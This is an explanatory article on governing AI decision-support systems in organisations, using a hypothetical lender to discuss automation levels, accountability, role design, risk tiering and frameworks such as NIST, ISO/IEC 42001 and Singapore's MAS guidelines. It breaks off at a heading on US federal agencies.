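# Organisational governance of AI decision-support systems: roles, accountability and human control

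## What is an AI decision-support system, and what does governing one involve?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking, recommendation or draft for a decision that the organisation expects that person to make. Lenders use these systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and public agencies to select benefit claims for checking. Governing one means deciding who may bring it into use, who tests it, who can depart from its output and who answers for the results.

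A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its software recommends approving or refusing each one, and staff make the final decision. Spending ten minutes on each file would take about 1,670 hours a month, or eleven full-time staff, while at two minutes per file, two people could nearly manage the work. The lender could state on its website that "our staff make every decision" in either case, but much of the governance problem lies in the difference between a ten-minute review and a two-minute one.

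Decision support differs from automated decisions and from agents. Decision-support software might recommend that a loan officer refuse a loan, rank emergency patients for a nurse, or flag a benefits claim for a caseworker to look into. An automated decision takes effect without a person having a real part in it, as when software refuses a loan, moves people down a hospital waiting list or cuts a benefit payment without anyone reviewing the result. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps itself. It might write to a loan applicant's employer to confirm a salary and then pay out the money, order blood tests and book hospital beds, or write to benefits claimants for missing papers and chase those who do not reply.

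The categories overlap, since an agent that pays out a loan on its own assessment has also produced an automated decision. Adding a person to the process does not always change the category. In the United Kingdom, draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently.

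### Where the idea came from, and what AI changed

Decision support is older than machine learning. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, classified management decisions by how fully they could be reduced to a procedure. If rules could cover all three phases of a decision, which were finding the problem, generating options and choosing one, a computer could do the whole job, as in simple stock control. If rules could not cover one or two of those phases, they called the decision semi-structured, and they thought a manager working with an interactive terminal held the most promise for decisions of this kind. Power, in *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, traces the term "decision support system" to the journal version of that article, while Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, credits Peter Keen with coining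 it later in the decade. Scott Morton (1979), in *Decision Support Systems*, described a class of problems on which manager and machine together make better decisions than either does alone.

A routine loan fits that description rather badly, because the decision is fairly structured and the lender could automate it. The software resembles what Steven Alter, who studied 56 decision-support systems in the 1970s, called a suggestion model. Power summarises this as a system that works out a specific suggested decision for a well-understood task. The loan officer may therefore be there for reasons that the 1970s literature hardly considered, such as a legal requirement, the occasional case that the data misdescribe, or the wish to have somebody who can answer for a refusal. These reasons are respectable, but they are not evidence that the officer improves the decisions. Scott Morton's "acid test"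 for a support system was whether its results affected the quality of the final decision.

Machine learning also changed what the person receives. A model trained on past loans produces a statistical estimate, for example that 7 per cent of borrowers with similar records failed to repay. Because this figure describes a group, one applicant's repayment or default does not prove it right or wrong. A reviewer (the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect) therefore learns little from single cases about how well the tool works.

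The reasons also became harder to inspect. In 1970 John Little, who built marketing models at MIT, asked that models for managers be robust, easy to control, simple and complete in the relevant detail. Power considers all four criteria still relevant. A model that combines hundreds of variables is hard to reconcile with at least the simplicity criterion. A language model adds another difficulty, because it can write fluent reasons for a refusal with no guarantee that they match the calculation behind the score.

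The third change is that employees can now bring in the software themselves. A manager in the 1970s needed a terminal, a computer and often a specialist to run the system, whom Scott Morton called a "chauffeur". Today a loan officer can paste an applicant's bank statements into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a summary. No committee approved that use, and it will not appear in the lender's AI inventory (its register of the AI systems it uses), so the lender does not know about the tool and cannot govern it.

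### From offering options to acting

Engineers were already grading how work is divided between people and machines. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned it into a general tool for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. The levels are as follows, with the lender's equivalent beside each.

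| Level | What the computer does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Staff read the file unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Software lists every loan product and term |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Software shortlists three offers |
| 4 | Suggests one | Software recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | One click accepts the refusal and sends the letter |
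| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at 5 p.m. unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Staff get a list of the day's refusals |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Staff can look a refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform | Staff hear only of cases the software selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nobody at the lender follows single cases |

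The lender's tool is at level 4 or 5, and only a button separates the two. One more small change to the workflow, perhaps made in a busy month to clear a backlog, would move it to level 6. None of these changes alters the model, so a governance process triggered only by retraining would miss them all.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the lender, software collects the credit file, computes the score and prints the letter with almost no human involvement, so the system is "advisory" only in choosing the action. They also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. A loan officer who once formed a view from the papers now checks the software's recommendation. This is a different task, and it encourages automation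 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or miss what it misses, despite evidence against it.

A human is *in* the loop when nothing takes effect until that person acts, as at levels 2 to 5 of the ladder. A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as at level 6 and, if the action is reversible, level 7. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a coarser scale of four levels, from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop", where the application normally completes its tasks with little or no human intervention. Being in or on the loop describes a person's place in the process but does not guarantee that they have the time, information or standing to act.

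In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng and colleagues proposed a newer scale that classifies agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The roles range from the operator, who directs everything, to the observer, who can only monitor. One open problem the paper lists for the approver is how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals", which applies equally to a loan officer on the two-hundredth file of the day. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, sets this scale beside one by Morris and colleagues that uses "consultant" differently. In Morris's scheme the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a human calls on it, while in Feng's the user is the consultant and the agent leads. A policy that permits "consultant-level" systems could therefore mean nearly opposite things, depending on the scale.

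### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Policies on AI tend to use "responsibility", "liability" and "accountability" interchangeably. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes them as closely related but different, and notes that their meanings vary between languages. Roughly, responsibility is having a task and a duty to do it properly. Liability is the legal consequence of a failure, such as compensation, a fine or an order to put things right. Accountability lies between the two, and is the one an organisation has to build for itself.

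The most useful definition of accountability comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would drop the last condition and treat reporting and debate as sufficient. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, obtain redress without having enforcement powers.

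Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition applies to other organisations too. At the lender, a reviewer answers to a team leader, the manager in charge of the tool answers to a risk committee, and the company answers to its regulator and the courts. Sending a monthly report on the model to a committee that never discusses it does not meet the definition, because nobody asks questions or passes judgement. Software cannot be the actor because it cannot face consequences, so "the system refused it" does not account for a refusal.

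It is hard to identify who should answer for a decision. Bovens discusses "the problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that an outsider cannot tell who contributed what. The Alan Turing Institute sees the same difficulty in AI projects, where delivery leads, data staff, technical experts, policy experts and implementers all shape the result. It divides accountability into answerability, which means that the humans who build and use the system must justify a decision, and auditability, which requires a record that others can check.

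Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign accountability within an organisation. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens finds the last of these the most morally adequate, because it judges people by their actual contribution rather than their formal position. One approach to governing AI, which may be called the advisory-tool approach, assumes that the system only advises and that a named person decides and answers for the result. Blaming that person can mean judging them by formal position, even though it looks like individual accountability, because a reviewer with two minutes and a pre-filled screen may have contributed very little to a refusal.

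### Who can see, who can refuse, who can stop

Bovens treats transparency as a precondition for accountability, though it is often offered as a substitute. Openness gives a forum information, but does not by itself create a forum that scrutinises anyone. Control, which means having power over conduct, is broader than accountability because it includes orders, budgets and rules set beforehand as well as judgement afterwards.

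Within an organisation, transparency depends on who can see what. A reviewer can see the reasons behind one recommendation, an analyst can see the pattern across thousands, and an auditor can see the record of who changed which setting. Institutional control depends on who can refuse a recommendation or a system, and who can stop a system. A reviewer can refuse (override) one recommendation, and a testing team may be able to refuse a whole system before anyone uses it. Stopping a system already in use requires authority over the business that depends on it, which usually belongs to someone more senior.

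Problems arise when these powers are held by people who do not talk to each other. The reviewer who can override a refusal cannot see that the tool refuses twice as many people from one district as from the next. The analyst who notices this pattern cannot change any decisions, so the finding has to reach somebody who can stop the tool. Otherwise, the lender has transparency about the disparity but no control over it.

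### One application, from data to letter

Suppose someone asks the lender for money to replace a van. Somebody could exercise control at each of these points.

1. The application arrives, and software adds a credit file and six months of bank transactions. Whoever approves the data sources can strike one off the list. The applicant has some control too, if the lender shows the file and corrects mistakes in it.
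2. The model produces its estimate, a 7 per cent chance of default. People who did not build the model and do not depend on its approval could have tested it earlier and refused to pass it. This is independent validation.
3. A cut-off converts the estimate into a recommendation. The lender's credit committee has set it at 6 per cent, so the software recommends refusal. At 8 per cent the same person, with the same estimate, would have come with a recommendation to approve.
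4. The file joins a queue and appears on a screen. Whoever designs that screen settles whether the reviewer sees the recommendation before the evidence or after it, and whether the bank transactions are one click away or absent.
5. The reviewer accepts the recommendation, overrides it or asks for more. Two thin months in the bank record may reflect a broken leg and not a failing business. A phone call would establish that, if the reviewer has time to make one.
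6. The software records the decision and releases it. The lender can hold refusals for a day while a second person reads a sample, and can require the record to show the recommendation, the decision and the reviewer's reason.
7. The letter goes out with reasons and an address for objections. An objection gives the applicant some control only if it reaches a person with the power to reverse the refusal.
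8. At the end of the month the system owner, the manager who answers for this one system throughout its use, looks at all 10,000 results and can suspend the tool.

The reviewer holds only the fifth of these. The last is the strongest in theory, but if the system owner suspends the tool, people must read the files unaided. A lender that staffed for two-minute reviews would then have two people for work that needs at least eleven.

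## How does an organisation turn principles into an operating model?

Many AI policies include statements such as "applicants can learn why they were refused". Staff cannot act on such a statement alone because it doesn't specify the task, the person responsible or the deadline. An operating model supplies these details. It is the set of roles, decision rights, procedures, records and resources an organisation uses to carry out a policy.

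### One principle at the lender

The lender first has to decide what it means for a refused applicant to "learn why". A letter saying that someone "did not meet our lending criteria" gives a reason, but the person who wanted a van can't act on it. If the letter says that the account was overdrawn in two of the last six months, that person can tell the lender about the broken leg, or point out that the bank statements belong to somebody else. The lender might therefore require every refusal letter to give the main factors that counted against the applicant, in terms the applicant can check.

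The control is a software block that holds back a refusal letter until the letter lists the factors that most raised this applicant's estimate, and the reviewer has confirmed them or written a different reason. The system owner is responsible for the control and needs the authority to stop letters going out. Without a single owner, the data team that calculates the factors and the compliance team that drafts the letters could each assume that the other checks the letters against the factors. For evidence, someone outside the lending team draws 200 refusals at random each month and compares each letter with the stored factors and the reviewer's note. If there are ten mismatches, the failure threshold, the system owner stops the letters until the lender finds the cause.

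A sample of 20 letters would detect problems much less reliably than a sample of 200. If 8 per cent of letters gave the wrong reasons, about 320 people a month would receive one, but a sample of 20 would miss them all in roughly one month out of five. A sample of 200 would reach the threshold in about nineteen months out of twenty. It is less reliable when the true error rate is close to the threshold. At exactly 5 per cent, it would reach the threshold only slightly more than half the time. The lender may reasonably choose a different sample size and threshold, but it has to set both, because otherwise nobody has to act on the result of the monthly check.

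Even a control that works falls short of the principle, because it tests only whether the letter matches the model's factors, and an accurate letter can still confuse its reader. A low number of objections would not show that applicants understand their refusals, since people who have given up also stay silent. The lender could phone thirty refused applicants each quarter and ask them why it turned them down, which would be cheap and is probably the closest test of what the policy promised.

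### The chain from policy to retirement

The lender can run this control only if it knows that the tool exists, has stored the factors and can tell which model version produced them. These conditions depend on a longer series of steps, which starts before anyone uses a system and ends after everyone has stopped using it.

| Step | Input | Decision | Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
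| Policy | Law, the board's appetite for risk, the uses staff want | Which uses to permit, restrict or ban | Approved policy with an owner and a review date | Each team makes its own rules |
| AI inventory | Purchases, projects, staff declarations, suppliers' updates | Whether the policy covers this system, and who owns it | Entry with purpose, business area and owner | Nobody governs a tool that nobody has listed |
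| Risk tier | Purpose, people affected, type of model, how staff use the output | How much testing, approval and monitoring the system needs | Rating with reasons | A note-taking tool and a loan tool get the same scrutiny |
| Approval before use | Test results, independent validation, the planned review process | Approve, approve with conditions, or refuse | Signed decision with conditions and an expiry date | A pilot becomes permanent by default |
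| Documentation | Design choices, data sources, cut-offs, known weaknesses | What a stranger would need in order to check the system | Technical file, reviewer instructions, decision log | Knowledge leaves with the people who built the system |
| Monitoring | Repayments, overrides, complaints, results by group | Continue, investigate or suspend | Dated reports with the action taken | The model gets worse and nobody notices |
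| Incident handling | A breached threshold, a complaint, a report from staff | How serious it is, whom to tell, what to put right | Incident log with cause and remedy | The fault returns, and the people it harmed never hear of it |
| Change control | A proposed change to model, data, cut-off, screen or staffing | Whether the change needs new tests or a new tier | Version history | The system in use is no longer the one the organisation approved |
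| Retirement | A replacement, repeated failure, the end of a supplier's support | When to switch off, what takes over, which records to keep | Closure record and archived model | Old scores still feed other systems, and late complaints have no answer |

The order is less strict than it looks in a table. For example, most of the documentation has to exist before approval, because whoever approves the system needs to read it.

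An inventory of AI systems can be short. In *AI Governance Operating Model*, a guide from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Carney and Davis (2026) suggest listing the systems in use, their main uses, the business areas that use them and the person responsible for each. Some organisations may also want to record proposed high-risk systems and the conditions attached to approvals. For a decision-support system, these fields omit how staff use the output. "Credit tool, retail lending" could describe a tool that suggests a refusal or one that sends the refusal at 5 p.m. unless somebody objects. The lender should also record what the reviewer sees, how many minutes each file gets and what happens if nobody acts.

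The inventory will be incomplete if it relies only on purchasing records. Carney and Davis note that organisations also acquire AI inside other products, and they use the term "shadow AI" for unapproved tools such as the loan officer's chatbot. Organisations might find more of these tools by letting staff declare them without penalty than by banning them.

Good records make it quicker to review decisions after a fault. Suppose a fault in the bank-data feed makes the software treat missing income as zero for three days. At 4,000 refusals a month, the lender sends about 400 in that time. If it logged the data and model version behind every recommendation, staff can find and reread those files in about 67 hours, at ten minutes each. If it stored only the final decisions, they would have to reread the whole month's refusals, which would take about 670 hours.

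A lender using a loan tool eventually finds out which approved borrowers failed to repay, though this may take a year or more. It never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can count its wrong approvals but hardly any of its wrong refusals, however good its records are. Complaints and successful objections offer some clues. The lender could also approve a small random sample of applicants whose estimated risk is just over the cut-off and check whether they repay. If it did this for 100 applicants like the one who wanted the van, each with an estimated 7 per cent chance of default, it should expect about seven defaults. It would lose money on those loans, but it would get information it could not get any other way.

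Change control has to cover cut-offs and workflow as well as retraining. If the lender buys the tool, the provider (the organisation that builds or supplies it) may also update the model without any action by the lender. The contract therefore has to require the provider to give notice early enough for the lender to rerun its tests.

### What the general frameworks settle and what they leave open

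Carney and Davis organise an operating model around four questions, and recommend first asking why the organisation wants AI. Under "strategy", the board decides how AI should serve the organisation's objectives and how much risk it will accept, which may differ between tools for staff and tools that affect customers. Under "structure", it makes one senior executive accountable for AI governance and establishes how high-risk uses are approved and reported. "Practices" are the legal checks, risk assessments, policies and inventory, and "enablers" are the data, infrastructure, training and contact with customers, staff and suppliers that the rest depends on. The organisation can build these in parallel.

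They also suggest indicators for board reports, including return on investment, committee activity and staff training. The most useful for the lender is a report on how far governance matches practice. Training figures alone could show the board that every reviewer has been trained, but not that each has only two minutes per file.

In the institute's 2025 survey of 419 Australian corporate leaders, about 15 per cent felt confident in their organisation's AI governance, three-quarters reported strong interest but weak formal governance, and about 10 per cent had not engaged with AI. No more than 28.2 per cent of the organisations used any one of the practices listed in the survey, which ranged from ethics principles to monitoring. Because the leaders were reporting on their own organisations, actual governance may be weaker than these figures suggest.

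The model is a sensible checklist for a board, but Carney and Davis do not compare results between organisations that follow it and those that do not. KPMG, one of the two companies they name as leaders, is also an advisory partner of the programme behind the guide. Carney and Davis leave each organisation to define its own tiers, tests and thresholds, and they say little about the working conditions of the person who reviews an output.

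The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map places a system in its context, Measure tests it and Manage deals with the risks found. Govern runs through the other three, and NIST divides it into six groups of outcomes:

- policies and procedures, including an inventory and a safe way to retire systems
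- accountability, training and the responsibility of executives
- a diverse workforce, and defined roles for people who work with or oversee AI
- a culture in which teams consider and communicate risk
- engagement with people outside the team, including those the system affects
- control of risks from third-party software and data.

NIST describes the state an organisation should reach and leaves the method to the organisation. It also does not set a tolerable level of risk. The lender could claim to have achieved the outcome on human oversight roles by writing a clear and complete description of a two-minute review. The lender itself would have to ask whether two minutes is enough, probably under Measure.

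ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, differs in that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. It covers management systems, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Under it, an organisation repeatedly plans, acts, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. For the refusal letters, the lender would set an objective, such as giving correct reasons in at least 95 per cent of them, and run the control. It would then check the monthly samples, put the process through internal audit, report to senior management and record what it did about any failure.

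An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as impact assessment, data, the system life cycle and suppliers. The organisation states which it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. It also chooses the scope of the system and its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has a working cycle within a stated scope, not that the loan tool is accurate or fair. A lender's certificate could cover only its customer-service chatbot, so anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope statement first.

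### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

A supervisor can go further than a standards body because it oversees one industry and can inspect its firms. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

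MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, and in mid-2024 it reviewed how banks managed the risks of their AI models. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024) reports that the good practices it found included updated risk policies and forums that brought different departments together. These steps led to draft guidelines, on which MAS consulted from November 2025 to January 2026.

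MAS summarised the final guidelines as four expectations, listed in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Firms should strengthen oversight with clear accountabilities, manage AI risks across the life cycle, manage the risks of third-party AI, and apply the guidelines in proportion to their risk. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the board and senior management have to set the risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* is the fullest public account, but it describes the draft guidelines. The table combines its details of the draft with the dates in the final guidelines.

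| Area | What MAS expected of firms in the draft | Date in the final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board and senior management answer together for adequate risk frameworks and foster a suitable risk culture | 7 October 2027 |
| Risk management systems | Identify every use of AI, keep an inventory, rate each use, assign these tasks to named roles | 7 October 2027 |
| Life-cycle controls | Controls from first design to decommissioning, in proportion to the rating | 7 October 2028 |
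| Capability and capacity | Competent, trained staff and resilient technology | 7 October 2028 |

The final guidelines therefore keep the draft's four areas. Under the draft, using a third party's AI did not reduce a firm's accountability, and CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the final version keeps this position, including for AI that a third party operates. MAS first proposed a single twelve-month transition, as Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) notes, but later gave firms a second year for half of the work. Individual sentences may also have changed, so a firm writing its own procedures should take definitions from the final October text and treat the draft as background.

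The draft's life-cycle controls cover most of the chain described above. Under the draft, firms should use representative data that are fit for purpose, test each system in proportion to its rating, secure it, and document its development well enough for an independent person to understand it and perhaps reproduce its results. The rating also determines how much explanation a use of AI requires. At the lender, a higher tier would therefore strengthen the case for giving specific reasons in refusal letters.

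Under the draft, firms should give the people who monitor AI the necessary capabilities and authority, design systems so that human oversight is feasible, and review these arrangements regularly. A lender whose reviewers need four clicks to reach the bank transactions would struggle to meet the design expectation, however well it trains them.

Phasing the dates in this order is logical, because a firm cannot match controls to a rating it has not yet made. But between October 2027 and October 2028, a lender could know from its own inventory that a tool belongs in the highest tier before the guidelines call for the matching tests and human oversight. The guidelines also leave trained staff to the later phase, although the review depends on them. A prudent lender would apply these controls to its high-tier systems early and use the extra year for the rest.

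The force of the guidelines is open to some argument. Hogan Lovells described the draft as non-binding, but thought MAS was now more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters considered the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, yet detailed enough to require major compliance work. MAS reported "strong support" for its principles-based approach, but ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, objected that parts of the draft duplicated existing MAS frameworks. The objection is reasonable, because a bank may already list its credit model in a register of statistical models, and adding the same tool to a second register with a different owner would be worse than keeping one. Carney and Davis likewise recommend fitting AI risk assessment into the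 existing risk process.

For firms that want more practical help, MAS published a handbook in March 2026 through Project MindForge, which it had run with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies. The handbook covers conventional, generative and agentic AI. It has four sections that match the draft guidelines, 17 "considerations" with suggested practices for each, and accompanying case studies. Because the practices come from the industry that MAS supervises, they are probably feasible but not necessarily demanding. Tan reports that MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

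### Rating the tool, and testing the word "advisory"

The draft asked firms to rate each use of AI by impact, complexity and reliance. Impact means the possible consequences for the firm, its customers and others if the system fails. Complexity depends on the technology, its application and the data. Reliance covers how much autonomy the firm gives the system and how much human oversight the surrounding process includes.

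Impact and complexity are fairly easy to rate from a description. An applicant who is wrongly refused can lose a van and the income that depends on it, so the lender might rate impact 3 out of 3. It might rate complexity 2 for a statistical model that combines a credit file with bank transactions. Reliance is harder to rate because the score depends largely on how the lender describes its own process. If it writes "advisory only, staff make every decision", the natural score is 1.

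Because that score assumes people review the tool's output, the lender puts the tool in a lower tier. The lower tier brings less monitoring, so the lender may never check whether people do review the output. To avoid this, the lender should measure how much reviewers rely on the tool.

One way to measure an organisation's dependence on a tool is to look at what happens when the tool is unavailable. If a lender has two reviewers but would need eleven to do the work without the tool, it depends on the tool, whatever its policy states.

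Another is a blind comparison. Suppose experienced staff decide 400 files without seeing the recommendation and differ from the tool on 48 of them, or 12 per cent. When they can see the recommendation in ordinary work, staff override it in 1 per cent of cases. The gap of 11 percentage points suggests that on about 1,100 applications a month, staff accept a result they would not have reached alone. This shows that the recommendation shapes many of the decisions, which is what a reliance score should measure. On these figures, the lender's score is 3. The gap does not show that the tool is wrong, because two people reading the same file also disagree, and the tool may be more consistent than either.

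The way the lender combines the three scores also matters.

| Rule for combining scores | Reliance as claimed (3, 2, 1) | Reliance as measured (3, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0, medium | 2.7, high |
| Product, out of 27 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest single score | 3, high | 3, high |

If the scores are averaged, calling the tool "advisory" without evidence is enough to move it down a tier, and if they are multiplied, it cuts the score by two-thirds. Using the highest single score prevents this, but can put so many systems in the top tier that a committee has no time to examine any of them properly. A reasonable compromise is to rate every system first as if there were no reviewer, and to lower the rating only if the department that wants lighter treatment can show that review changes outcomes.

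The loan tool goes into the highest tier under that rule. The lender needs independent validation before use, approval from someone above the lending department, and monthly monitoring with results split by district. It also has to rate the tool again whenever anyone changes the cut-off, the screen or the number of minutes per file.

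## Which roles and committees are involved, and who may decide what?

Putting the loan tool in the highest risk tier commits the lender to testing, approval and monthly monitoring, and each needs a person who can act on the result. Organisations often fail to name that person. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025), a University of Technology Sydney guide, cites a survey in which 77 per cent of organisations thought they could design and build AI responsibly, but only 25 per cent had clearly designated who was responsible for it.

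### What each role may decide

The lender might define its main roles as follows.

| Role | May decide | Must know | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | How much risk the lender accepts, and who runs the company | Which high-tier systems exist, what has gone wrong, what auditors found | Shareholders and the regulator |
| Accountable executive, sometimes called chief AI officer | Whether a high-tier system goes live, and whether to accept the risk that remains | Test results, likely harm to applicants, staffing | Chief executive and board |
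| AI governance committee | Risk tiers, common standards, conditions on approval | The whole AI inventory | Accountable executive |
| System owner | Daily running of one system, and its suspension | Overrides, complaints, repayments, results by district, minutes per file | Head of lending |
| Independent validator | Whether the system passes its tests | Data, design, cut-off, and how staff use the output | Chief risk officer |
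| Legal and privacy staff | Whether to block a use that would break the law | Lending, discrimination and data protection law, supplier contracts | Chief legal officer |
| Reviewer | One application at a time | The file, the reasons for the recommendation, the tool's known weaknesses | Team leader |
| Internal audit | What to examine and when | Everyone else's records | Audit committee of the board |

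The lender can combine roles rather than hire eight new employees. Its lawyer might also handle privacy, and Spink and Davis accept that in a small company AI decisions may rest with the chief executive. But two combinations defeat the purpose of separating roles. A system owner who also validates the tool is checking their own work, and an auditor who designed the approval process cannot later judge it independently.

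A single executive should be accountable. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives because sharing can dilute it. Spink and Davis suggest the chief operations officer, the chief risk officer or a chief AI officer, and each choice has a drawback. A chief operations officer with a target for faster decisions has a reason to approve a tool that delivers them. A chief risk officer who approves the launch has taken over a business decision and can no longer challenge it from outside. Suppose the lender chooses its chief operations officer and lets the chief risk officer's validators block a launch.

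Some organisations instead make an existing department responsible for AI. In a survey by an association of privacy professionals, which Spink and Davis cite, the most common choices were privacy (22 per cent), legal and compliance (22 per cent), IT (17 per cent) and data governance (10 per cent). Privacy may rank so high partly because a privacy association ran the survey. Each department sees only part of the loan tool. Privacy staff know how to assess the use of personal data, but a tool can handle bank statements lawfully and still refuse loans to the wrong people. IT staff often lead the introduction of AI, so they would be overseeing their own project.

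### The three lines, and where they blur

Banks commonly arrange such roles in three lines, and Schuett applies the same model to companies that develop and deploy AI. The first line runs the product and manages its risks. At the lender, it consists of the head of lending, the system owner and the reviewers. The second line consists of risk, validation and compliance staff, who support the first line with expertise and challenge it. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two. It reports to the board of directors, while the first two lines belong to management. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they need a source within the company that executives do not control.

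The check on refusal letters shows how the work is divided. The system owner sends the letters and stops sending them if the monthly sample fails. Risk staff draw the sample and set the failure threshold. An auditor later checks whether the samples were random and whether the owner stopped sending letters after a failure.

In practice, people's work shifts from one line to another. Lawyers belong to the second line if they only give opinions, but Schuett places them in the first if they are responsible for the company's compliance. A validator who tells the data team how to fix the model and then tests the fixed version is testing their own advice. Schuett also notes that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could do second-line work but rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk.

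The reviewer's position is the easiest to misunderstand. Loan officers who review the software's output belong to the first line, because they report to a team leader in lending and have a queue to clear. A lender may present them as a check on the software, which sounds like second-line work, but it lacks independent challenge to the tool if it relies on these officers to provide it.

The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is more evidence for internal audit alone, though some of it is based on perceived reductions in risk. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit.

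Critics quoted by Schuett argue that first-line managers have often had incentives to put profit before caution, and that second-line staff may lack the skill or independence to challenge them. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett does not think these faults invalidate the model, and expects its effect to depend mostly on how a company implements it. The lender could sensibly start by giving validators direct access to the decision log, so that they do not rely on extracts prepared by the lending department.

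### Central, federated and mixed structures

Spink and Davis treat two design choices as fundamental: whether to create a new body for AI or extend an existing one, and whether to place authority at the centre or in the business units. They recommend a dedicated body for most organisations, perhaps only until the ordinary risk committees have learned about AI. Extending an existing committee avoids duplication and may suit a firm with a few low-risk uses. They think this is probably not enough for regulated firms or for AI that could significantly affect customers, and the lender meets both conditions.

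In a central structure, one body approves every system. This keeps standards consistent, but a committee that has to approve the note-taking tool as well as the loan tool soon becomes a bottleneck. In a federated (decentralised) structure, each business unit approves its own systems. The people deciding know the work, but the car-loan and mortgage departments may test the same software differently, and no executive has an overview of all the systems. In a mixed structure, units approve low- and medium-risk uses under common rules and send high-risk ones to the central body. Spink and Davis want central approval for high-risk uses, even if an organisation delegates other decisions.

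The evidence for central control is suggestive at best. Spink and Davis cite a review in which Australia's securities regulator examined 624 AI uses at 23 financial firms and found that the more mature firms took a central approach, while the less mature ones generally did not. But the regulator seems to have regarded clear ownership and an AI committee as signs of maturity, so the finding may be partly circular. Spink and Davis also cite a survey in which organisations with an AI governance committee reported fewer problems when developing AI, but organisations that can afford a committee may have fewer problems for other reasons.

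A mixed structure works only if the right cases reach the centre. Spink and Davis ask for explicit and verifiable escalation triggers, such as the potential for serious customer harm. Under that trigger, the head of lending would have to judge the potential harm from a tool their own department wants. A trigger such as "any software whose output a loan officer sees before deciding" is cruder, but an auditor can check it by looking at a screen.

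The centre also needs enough staff and authority to handle what it receives. At the US Department of Defense, a chief digital and AI officer sets policy on responsible AI, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), GAO, which audits for Congress, recommended that this officer define the roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency of the forum where they all settle problems. In August 2025 the department had moved the officer down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to an under secretary. By February 2026 the office that oversees responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

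Wherever a committee sits, its charter has to specify whether it advises or can reject proposals. Spink and Davis describe how the drug company AstraZeneca separates these functions. Its AI Resolution Board reviews and approves high-risk uses, while a Responsible AI Consultancy Service guides teams without immediately putting them through formal review. This separation is sensible because a team will probably take a doubtful idea to an adviser sooner than to a body that can reject it.

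A committee with a veto can stop a launch that the head of lending wants, but it also lets executives leave awkward decisions to a group in which nobody is personally accountable. If the committee is only advisory, a named executive makes the decision and can ignore its advice. As a compromise, the lender could let the executive overrule the committee, but only in writing and with a copy to the directors' risk committee.

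### A public case: US federal agencies

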